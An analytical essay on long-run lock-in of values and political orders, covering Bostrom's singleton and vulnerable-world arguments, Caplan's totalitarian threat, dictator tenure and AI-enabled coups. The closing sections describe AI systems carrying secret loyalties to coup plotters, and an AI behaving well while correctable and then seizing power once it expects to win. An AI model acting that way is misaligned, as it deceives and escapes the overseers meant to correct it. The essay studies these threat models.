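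People might also make their own beliefs permanent. Once scientists understood minds well enough, a religious believer could make their faith immune to any future evidence, and a party loyalist could make their loyalty irrevocable. MacAskill thinks ordinary people might face strong social pressure to give themselves an unshakeable horror of views their community condemns. Someone who chose to want to obey a religious teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would have no wish to reverse the choice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that believers might alter their children's beliefs too. Such choices matter most for the long run if the people who make them also hold power for a very long time.

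The end of technological upheaval would remove one of the main reasons societies change, though it would not fix anybody's values. The pace of invention would probably slow well before technological maturity. Better forecasting would also make rulers less likely to lose power through a blunder. Karnofsky adds that most governments today keep changing things because they are trying to improve people's lives. If technology left little to improve, more of them might prefer to leave society as it was.

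### Lock-in escape velocity

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggested that rulers could become secure in stages. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government secure their position for ten years, use that decade to secure another twenty, use those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on.

The risks in the table below are invented for illustration. Each period is twice as long as the last. In one case, the order has a 10% chance of failing in every period. In the other, the chance starts at 10% and halves each period.

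| Periods completed | Years since the start | Orders surviving, constant 10% risk | Orders surviving, halving risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 30 | 81% | 86% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 7 | 1,270 | 48% | 81% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 17% | 81% |
| 37 | 1.4 trillion | 2% | 81% |
| No end | Unlimited | 0% | 81% |

If the risk per period is constant, every order eventually fails, but the share that survives falls very slowly because the periods keep getting longer. About one order in six lasts more than a million years. If the risk instead halves each period, about 81% last indefinitely, and more than three-quarters of the failures happen in the first thirty years. Most of the struggle over the long-run future would then take place within a single generation.

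Even in the constant case, the yearly risk has to halve from each period to the next, because the periods double in length while the risk per period stays at 10%. By the seventeenth period, the yearly risk must be about 1 in 6 million. Arbesman's ancient empires did not become more secure in this way. With their average lifetime of 220 years, an empire had about a 4% chance of falling in its first decade, 17% in the third period of the table and 52% in the fifth. Surviving for ten years is therefore not enough to achieve lock-in escape velocity, which also requires each period of security to produce much better means of control.

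MacAskill thinks a group could soon reach "lock-in escape velocity", meaning it stays in power long enough to gain new means of control that keep it there longer still, because AGI would deliver such means in quick succession. On this view, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to make an order permanent. He thinks lock-in escape velocity is probably already achievable, since a group that entrenched itself now might still be in power when AGI arrived.

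### Why soon, and why anyone would want it

MacAskill's case for this century starts with when AGI is likely to arrive. In August 2025, when he wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100, on one definition. He also expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, making its capabilities grow faster and faster. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his paper, he put the chance of one starting within ten years at more than one in three.

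According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. If that continues until AI systems can do as much research as people, total research will start to grow at roughly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress would then probably take less than a decade. Politics would not speed up to match. If the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum.

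Rulers would have good reasons to secure their position during such a period, some of which most people would accept. New biological weapons might become easy to make, and AI might produce extremely persuasive new ideologies. Widespread surveillance could reduce some of these dangers, but it would also make the rulers harder to remove. MacAskill expects the country or alliance that leads in AI to become much more powerful than the rest, though that is a separate dispute. Rulers who expected to live indefinitely would also have a selfish reason to protect the existing order for ever, and AI could advise them on how to do it.

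Ideology provides another motive. Whatever someone values, staying in power helps them protect it. MacAskill suggests that leaving the future open might seem reckless, since a liberal society might one day fall to fascists, and a fascist would have the same fear of liberals. He gives historical examples of attempts to destroy rival beliefs. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and required everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people.

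These cases are good evidence that many rulers would try to entrench themselves, but weaker evidence that rulers want to fix their values permanently. Stalin killed people who might have replaced him, but he changed his policies when it suited him and might have refused any technology that prevented this. MacAskill could reply that this makes little difference, because a ruler who never gives up power but sometimes changes his mind would still have a lasting effect on how good the future is.

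### Would a permanent order form sooner or later?

Lock-in might be likely in the long run even if most governments never wanted it. Karnofsky argues that a society opposed to lock-in would have repeated chances to change its mind, but one in favour might need only a few years to make its choice permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reason that any fixed yearly chance of entering a permanent state makes entry nearly certain eventually.

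By itself, this gives no reason to expect lock-in soon. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 amounts to only a 1% chance in any given century. For a one-in-three chance by 2100, the yearly chance would have to be about 1 in 180 from now on. Karnofsky suggests that digital people, whose minds run on computers, could shorten the wait because they could think much faster than biological humans. At 200 times human speed, they would experience 10,000 years in the second half of this century. If the 1 in 10,000 chance applied to each year they experienced rather than each calendar year, the chance of lock-in over that half-century would be 63%. Nobody knows whether political change among digital people would speed up in proportion.

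Lasting precautions could also keep lock-in from ever becoming likely. If the yearly chance started at 1 in 10,000 and halved every thousand years, the chance of lock-in ever happening would be about 18%. Extinction could also come first, and the odds of that would be even if extinction and lock-in were equally likely each year.

A supposedly permanent state might also have some small chance of ending. *Until the stars burn out*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, gives a guess of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion for the yearly chance that a state run by a powerful AI system ends, with only 50% confidence in that range. The upper figure comes from the 99.999% reliability that telephone and electricity networks aim for, which, as the post notes, measures temporary faults rather than permanent failure. Such a state could end through a disaster, or because the AI decided that something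 else served its goals better. A more intelligent AI might notice such an alternative sooner.

Even with such small risks, a long-lived order might not settle the long-run future. If long-lived orders formed with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and collapsed with a yearly chance of 1 in a million, civilisation would spend about 99% of its time under one of them. But over a billion years, about a thousand such orders would rise and fall. The first would matter a great deal to the people who lived under it, but it would fix the rest of the future only if it shaped the orders that followed.

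### Doubts about whether it will happen

Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In 2021 he described his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since written one, but it mainly addresses whether lock-in is feasible. Karnofsky also doubts that technology would remove every source of change. It could end ageing and most natural disasters, but rival societies could still attack one another, and he leaves open whether that competition will end.

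He thinks most of his wider argument would survive without lock-in, because this could still be the last century in which humans as we know them are the main force in the world. He also suggests that this century would be decisive even if the future stayed open. If permanent rule, predictable competition and an unpredictable future are all possible, and this century determines which happens, then establishing an unpredictable future might be the most important event of all. The conclusion follows from the premise that this century determines the outcome, but a sceptic will mainly doubt that premise. If the next century could reverse the choice, this one would be much less special.

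The philosopher Derek Parfit introduced the idea that we live at the "hinge of history", a time that is uniquely important for how well the rest of history goes. MacAskill once argued that the present is very unlikely to be especially influential in this way. *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) replies that MacAskill's definition of an influential time was ambiguous, and criticises both of his arguments. MacAskill's estimate of a one-third fall in variance does not strictly contradict his earlier view, because it leaves most of the variance for later centuries, any of which could matter more. But a third would still be an extraordinary amount for one century to settle if civilisation lasts for millions of years, so the estimate needs strong evidence. MacAskill's evidence is mostly about what new technology would allow.

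### Lock-in that nobody intends

Doubts about motives matter less if societies can drift into a fixed outlook by accident. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues propose that chatbots could cause this. A chatbot learns opinions from its users and repeats them, and the users mistake the repetition for independent support. They become more confident, the next version of the chatbot learns from their greater confidence, and the cycle repeats. In their mathematical model, one AI and 100 people will settle on a false belief if the AI and the people each give the other's opinions more than a tenth of the weight they give their own. Real people may trust a large crowd less than the model assumes. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a private talk with five friends.

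The team then simulated 100 agents, each played by a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising the agents' own beliefs. Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1 on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, the group ended up near 0.1 or 0.9. On whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, the agents began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

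This shows that the feedback can occur among language models, but people might behave differently. The experimenters told the agents how much to trust the authority, and the agents received no new evidence about the world. Because the same model ran every agent, its biases may also have helped push the group to one side.

To study real users, the researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured the diversity of users' messages by how widely the messages were spread across the tree, focusing on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. If the hypothesis is right, this diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward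 when a new version of the chatbot, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one.

The results were mixed. On the main measure, diversity fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at all three version changes for which the team had data, though one of these results depended on how they measured diversity. When they analysed the heaviest 1% of users, controlling for differences between individuals and changes over time, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after an update, but only two were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07).

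Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Something else might have changed around the time of the updates, so they recommend randomised experiments. The data also record what people wrote to a chatbot about, which may differ from what they believe. Someone who asks about fewer political subjects has not necessarily become more certain of anything. A year of data on two old families of models cannot show whether a loss of diversity would last for decades, let alone become irreversible. Fact-checking could reverse it, as could AI systems that learn from sources other than human opinion, but the paper does not establish how strong these forces are.

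## The case for a single world authority

Some philosophers would welcome a lasting world order headed by a single authority, because they think independent powers cannot solve certain problems however wisely each behaves. Bostrom makes this argument for any such authority, which he calls a singleton, and not only for a world government, though he also lists what could go wrong.

### Problems that independent powers may be unable to solve

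Two hostile states may both prefer disarmament to an arms race. But each is safer with weapons whatever the other does, so both arm, and both end up poorer and in more danger than if neither had armed. Bostrom thinks a world with many independent powers may never solve some such problems, and he names four that could affect the whole future of humanity.

Arms races are the most familiar problem that a singleton could prevent. They waste money even when nobody fights, and with future weapons they could end in extinction. Space settlement could bring a similar race. A model by Hanson predicts that, without a singleton, settlers would burn up resources in their hurry to stay ahead. A technological breakthrough could also produce extreme inequality if one state, group or person used superintelligence to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources. The winner might then become a singleton,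 but Bostrom argues that a singleton formed beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. Finally, evolution may favour traits that almost nobody values, and a singleton could deliberately change which traits help their bearers to multiply.

Only some of these benefits follow from a singleton's power alone. A singleton could prevent any threat to its supremacy, so it would have no rival worth arming against, and arms races between great powers would end whether the singleton was good or bad. A fair division of wealth would also require that the singleton wanted one.

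### Will a singleton form?

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question and gives no date, but thinks it more likely true than not. Part of his evidence is the historical trend towards larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to today's regional alliances and international organisations.

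The long trend is real. According to *More People and Yet Fewer States*, the number of separate tribes and states fell from tens of thousands to a few hundred over 5,000 years, while the world's population grew from 10 million to 8 billion. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, extend the trend into the future. They use an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight than small ones. The usual formula is

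*N* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …),

where each *p* is one state's share of the world's population or land. If one state had half the world's people and five others had a tenth each, the effective number would be 1 / (0.25 + 0.05), or about 3.3.

The effective number would reach one around the year 3700 if measured by land, and around 5000 if measured by population. When Taagepera and Nemčok also account for the size of the largest states, they arrive at about 4600. They warn that projections are not predictions, and their own results are a reason for caution. They find that the effective number by population tends to be the square root of the effective number by land. If that held exactly, both would reach one in the same year, but the two projections are 1,300 years apart.

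The recent past seems to show the opposite trend. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and 193 by 2011. Some new members were older states that joined late, but most became independent after 1945 as empires broke up. Papanikos (2026) describes a persistent upward trend in the number of states. The two trends can be compatible, because a plain count gives Tuvalu and China equal weight. If one of the five smaller states in the example split into ten equal parts, the count would rise from 6 to 15, but the effective number only from 3.3 to 3.4.

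The break-up of a very large state matters much more. If the state with half the world's people split into five equal parts, the effective number would triple to ten. Such reversals can happen quickly. The British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land around 1920 and had lost nearly all of it fifty years later, and the Soviet Union became fifteen countries in 1991. Taagepera and Nemčok observe that the number and size of states have often changed greatly within a hundred years, so the near future is hard to predict even if the trend continues for millennia.

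The trend is therefore weak evidence that a singleton will form, and almost no evidence that one will form this century. Small states have often merged because they feared a neighbour or because a neighbour conquered them. Fear of outsiders could not drive the last merger, since there would be no outsiders left. Nuclear weapons have also made conquering a great power far more dangerous. Alliances and international organisations fall well short of Bostrom's definition, because their strongest members can usually ignore them.

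Bostrom also points to technology and catastrophe. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI could make a singleton easier to form, though he notes that cryptography could make central control harder. A lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) might let one agency stop all others from catching up. Support for a singleton could also grow gradually, or suddenly after a disaster. The two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, but neither body could overrule a great power. These arguments don't depend on the historical trend, so its weaknesses don't affect them, but each relies on an event that may never occur.

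### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

A disaster severe enough to change minds might also ruin civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

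Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Making a real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Other physicists would have rediscovered the method, so governments could not have kept it secret for long, and they could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed.

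The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

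He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the damage | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | A few people with destructive motives gain the means of mass destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Global governance |
| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many people each gain by doing a little harm | Regulation that every state enforces |
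| 0 | "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that destroys the planet | An accident that careful people failed to foresee | More caution, if everyone able to use the technology shares it |

The American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is a partial precedent for the accident type. Scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the explosion was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. An earlier calculation, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, turned out to be correct.

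Bostrom thinks a cheap means of mass destruction would require extraordinarily effective policing. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred, a group he calls the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion, that is at least 8,000 people. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss at least 80, and if each of those destroyed a city, civilisation might not survive. Bostrom estimates that halving the size of this group through persuasion might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive.

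Changing ordinary motives would also be difficult. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their yearly income, but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He suspects a saving of less than 1% would tempt half the population. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2% to tempt half of them, the change would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between the old threshold and 2%.

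Stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and, in Bostrom's view, an existential catastrophe in itself. Slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones can delay a catastrophe, but it cannot protect a world in which destruction remains easier than defence. That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene if it detects suspicious activity. The system would cost $140 per person a year, or about $1.1 trillion for 8 billion people, which is a little under 1% of present world output.

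Policing within each country would not stop its government from starting a war, and it could make wars worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest conflicts have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. If states had weapons that let them safely strike first, preventing war would therefore require an institution that can order all states to give up those weapons and verify that they comply. Global governance would also be necessary for the weapons of mass destruction that are easiest to make, since a single country that refused to monitor its citizens could put everyone else at risk.

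### What Bostrom argues and what he recommends

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but holds that nobody should be confident it is false. He concludes that the possibility of a black ball is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, that the weight of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis, and that other considerations might outweigh it. He does not recommend building the Panopticon or a world government. He suggests starting with much more modest measures, such as background checks in some biological laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

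The argument supports only a narrow authority, one that can prevent wars between great powers and suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns. It need not control trade, culture or most law, and it need not be democratic. Bostrom says that a superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would satisfy this argument. But an institution that could disarm any state against its will would be close to a singleton, however little else it controlled.

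Bostrom argues that if governments wait until a black ball appears, they may have too little time to respond. Governments need years to build a surveillance system and often decades to negotiate a treaty, while a dangerous discovery could spread online in hours or days. Both superpowers recognised the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War, yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. As a compromise, governments could build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom admits that this would make oppression easier for anyone who later switched it on. He suggests designing it so that several independent bodies must consent before anyone can use it.

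In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an earlier draft, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He also argues that totalitarian rule helps to create the apocalyptic residual, so a surveillance state might produce some of the people it was meant to catch. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. The novel makes such a motive intelligible but is not evidence of how common it is. If Bostrom's estimate is right, even halving the number of such people would leave most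 of the danger.

### What a singleton could cost

If a state becomes cruel or stagnant today, the rest of the world limits the damage. Rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may reach it, and reformers can point to a more successful country as a model. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton would face none of these outside checks, and that if it went bad, the whole civilisation would too. A corrupted world government might never allow an experiment that could reveal a better way to live.

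He also acknowledges smaller drawbacks. Some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, and trying to create one by force could start a war between powerful states. Preventing one from forming could also be dangerous in some situations.

He responds to the worry about uniformity by arguing that a good singleton could deliberately maintain different societies within itself. People could then move between regions, and a successful region could serve as an example to the others. This would protect against honest mistakes, such as a ruinous economic policy that the centre might otherwise impose everywhere. It would offer much less protection against a centre that had turned malicious, because the regions would exist only with its permission. The safeguard would have to be in place early and very hard to remove, which would itself be a form of lock-in.

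### The older dispute over world government

Philosophers debated a world state long before weapons could end civilisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Dante reasoned in the early fourteenth century that two equal rulers in conflict need a third with authority over both, and so the world needs a single monarch. Thomas Hobbes thought individuals need a sovereign to escape violence, but he did not extend the argument to states. He reasoned that a state protects its subjects' work even when it has enemies abroad, so people suffer less from anarchy between states than they would from anarchy at home. The political theorist Alexander Wendt argues that this difference has weakened because destructive technology has made states as vulnerable as individuals. He considers a world state inevitable, partly for this reason and partly because he thinks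 states, like people, struggle for recognition until they form a common identity.

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known objection in 1795. He feared that laws would lose force as a government extended its range, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states, though he also regarded a world republic as the ideal. Scholars disagree about what he feared. *Kant on the despotic danger of a world state* reports Pauline Kleingeld's view that he opposed only the violent formation of a world state. The article argues against this view that violent origins cannot be what makes a state despotic, since Kant conceded that civil society usually began with violence.

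Kant feared that a world government would become a despotism, but he also expected it to collapse, partly because laws are harder to enforce over long distances. If AI could enforce laws equally well at any distance, that reason for expecting collapse would no longer apply, but his fear of tyranny still would.

In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism* (2019), the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö defends world government. He answers Kant by arguing that it should deal with problems no smaller body can solve, such as global warming, and leave alone any matter it would handle badly from a distance. He would like it to be accountable to an elected world parliament. But each country gains most if the others bear the costs of solving a shared problem and it does not, so the incentive that makes a world government necessary also prevents states from agreeing to create one. His earlier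 plan, in which states would gradually transfer military power to a democratised United Nations, might take centuries.

Because he thinks climate change requires urgent action, Tännsjö considers global despotism as a last resort, and his book *From Despotism to Democracy* (2023) advocates it as a stage on the way to global democracy. In the abstract for a University of Oslo seminar, he says that such a government need not threaten existing national democracies, though it would take away their sovereignty. The plan depends on the despots later giving up power or others being able to remove them. If advanced AI could keep a regime in place indefinitely, a despotism meant to be temporary would be far riskier than it was for earlier generations.

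Most of Tännsjö's colleagues reject even the democratic version. Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, defends a world state but notes that committed cosmopolitans such as Jürgen Habermas and Martha Nussbaum do not want one. Daniel Deudney, whose work on nuclear weapons Wendt drew on, is a recent critic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers a hierarchical world state impractical and proposes a federal order in which republics restrain one another, without the risk of despotism. Such an order would have to hold even when one member could gain enormously by breaking the rules, as in Bostrom's safe first strike. If it did, it might count as a singleton, since Bostrom's definition includes self-enforcing codes with no government above them.

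## The case that permanent tyranny is the chief danger

The economist Bryan Caplan fears that a world government created to prevent disasters could become the greatest disaster. He makes the case in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. Caplan thinks a universal despotism might last, though Kant expected one to collapse. His reason is that foreign influence did much to end or soften the worst regimes of the twentieth century, and a world state would have no other countries to influence it.

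Caplan defines totalitarian regimes as governments that try to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers by controlling ideas, the armed forces and the economy. Such regimes killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

### Why totalitarian regimes changed

Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Caplan finds no serious internal opposition to Hitler once he was dictator, and thinks a less aggressive foreign policy would have kept him in power for life. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their regimes were most secure while millions of their subjects starved, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. In Caplan's view, communist totalitarianism therefore ended because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it, not because it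 was unworkable.

Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and killed far fewer people than Stalin had. Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands after Mao's death. Mikhail Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union broke up. Caplan argues that the Soviet leadership could have prevented this by considering only hardliners for the top job in 1985, and that Mao could have made his system more durable by killing every suspected reformer, including Deng.

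Caplan thinks the successors lost faith mainly because richer and freer countries existed, and senior officials were the people most likely to see them. A regime could prevent demoralising comparisons by cutting off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then struggle to borrow foreign ideas and might fall so far behind that a rival could remove it at little risk.

A totalitarian world state would not face this choice. Its officials would have no better-run country to visit, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone, which would also make it easier to keep stable. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the twentieth century was, though a breakaway country might liberalise and make the others look bad.

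The evidence for this account is thin. Caplan himself says the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as basically one data point. Stalin's colleagues also had a reason to end the terror that didn't depend on foreign examples, since they had lived in fear of him. The heirs of a world dictator might have the same reason.

### Caplan's technologies and his estimate

Caplan argues that the main danger to totalitarian regimes was a secret sceptic rising through the party. The police could already suppress dissent among the public, so he doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer. He worries more about technologies that would keep secret sceptics out of the party, such as brain scans that detect disloyal thoughts, drugs that make people docile, and genetic tests or engineering that select for conformity. Life extension would remove the problem of succession by keeping the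 original leader alive. He concedes that a population made docile by such technologies would need less brutal treatment.

His estimate concerns a totalitarian world government that emerges within the next 1,000 years and lasts at least another 1,000. He gives one overall figure and four that depend on further conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents control its use | 3% |
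| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures are only his judgements, but they show which factors he thinks matter most. By his estimates, government control of genetic screening roughly triples the risk, and going from today's number of countries to a single one multiplies it by 250. The figures also imply that he gave a single world state at most a one-in-five chance of forming in that time, since a higher chance would push the total risk above 5%.

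Caplan's estimates also allow a rough comparison with Bostrom's argument for global governance. If a thousand-year tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction, and unification itself causes the extra risk of tyranny, a world state would be worth creating only if it cut the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points. Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. But he thinks people tend to exaggerate the danger of extinction, and that exaggerated fears could become the rationale for a world government.

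Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger is what it might become once nobody outside it remained free. He would rather keep countries competing for people and capital, leave new technologies to individuals, and scrutinise any government that tries to use them.

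### How much depends on a dictator's death

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University, estimated how much ageing contributes to the fall of dictators by fitting a statistical model to records of political leaders. Dictators in his data ruled for about 12 years on average. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite his finding that the average dictator would rule for only four more years, or about 16 in total, if nobody aged. If the yearly risk of losing power is treated as constant, it falls from 1 in 12 to 1 in 16 without ageing, so ageing accounts for about a quarter of the original risk.

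Most of the remaining danger to a ruler comes from the people around him. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means after 1945. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%, while popular uprisings removed 32 and foreign intervention 16. The count omits leaders who died naturally or left under constitutional rules, so it is little guide to how often age ends a dictator's rule. But it suggests that a dictator who stopped ageing would still run a considerable risk of being overthrown.

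Caplan and Sandberg disagreed about Stalin in particular. In a 2018 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Caplan put the chance that an unageing Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%. Stalin had died 65 years earlier, and a ruler with Sandberg's average risk of 1 in 16 a year would have less than a 2% chance of lasting that long. Caplan's figure implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 290.

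But Stalin was far from average. He had killed most of his potential rivals and ruled for more than two decades. An average also reveals little about the few dictators who matter most for lock-in. If just 2% of unageing dictators ruled for 1,000 years each, they would add about 20 years to the average. The historical record can't show whether such rulers would exist, because every dictator in it aged. Age may also matter more now. Jacob Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55.

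A dictator's death rarely brings down the regime. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that the regime survived in 92% of cases. The survivors include Stalin's and Mao's regimes, but in both countries the party used its power differently after the leader died. Caplan's claim about succession is more about a regime's values than its survival, so the 92% figure does not refute it. Sandberg's four-year figure does not measure values or survival.

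### Why rulers have needed other people

All these records come from a world in which dictators depended on other people. A ruler needs thousands of people to guard borders, collect taxes and run power stations, and those people can refuse, demand something in return or support a rival.

Refusal to obey orders has sometimes been decisive. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed within three days. In Beijing two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his soldiers against protesters, but the government found other commanders, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. Strikes in 1980 also forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union, though it imposed martial law the following year. Rulers' dependence on people limits them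 only when enough of those people withdraw their support together.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that the state's essential supporters start or allow many successful rebellions. Loyal AI systems in every critical job would prevent such rebellions.

Suppose an illegal order must pass through 20 officers, any of whom can stop it, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The order gets through only 12% of the time. If copies of one AI system fill all 20 posts, also with a 10% chance of refusing, they will probably all decide alike, and the order gets through about 90% of the time. The decision has in effect moved from 20 officers to whoever trained the system. Good training could make this an advantage, because a system that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse in all 20 posts.

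### Coups that use AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group, or even one person, could exploit this change to seize power over a country. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that put loyalty to the leader above the law. An AI company's executives could build secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies later adopted. A small group could also gain sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, cyber-attack or weapons design, which would give it the equivalent of a huge, talented staff.

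The proposed safeguards aim to restore the checks that human staff used to provide. Developers would train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and military systems would have to obey the law rather than any individual. Independent auditors would check the systems for hidden loyalties. Several bodies, including those that oversee the government, would have access to the most capable systems, so that no group had them to itself. Armed forces could buy AI systems from more than one developer, so that a single corrupted system could not control the whole military.

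Training AI to refuse is the cheapest of these measures, but anyone who controls the training can reverse it, so its value depends on the audits and on dividing control among several bodies. Such rules are also much easier to agree on before anyone knows who would gain from breaking them.

Caplan gave one reply long before the paper appeared. Bostrom had suggested to him that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could let one country subjugate the rest without any democratic step towards world government. Caplan thought modern communications made it highly implausible that the first country could keep its monopoly for long enough. If he is right, exclusive access is much less dangerous. His reply applies less to a president who puts AI in charge of the army, who would need to control only the state's own forces. But such a coup would produce a dictatorship in one country, which the rest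 of the world could still outcompete, isolate or remove.

People who used AI to attempt a coup might not keep the power they seized. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that they would have to trust AI systems to take control and could not easily use other people to check those systems, so any system with its own goals could very easily seize power for itself. The comment concedes that if the AI did hand power to the people behind the coup, that would be evidence that alignment was working.

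### Sudden takeover by AI

An AI system could overthrow people without hating them. The usual argument is that training may give a system goals its developers didn't intend, and that power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. A capable system might therefore behave well while people could still correct it, then act against them once it expected to win.

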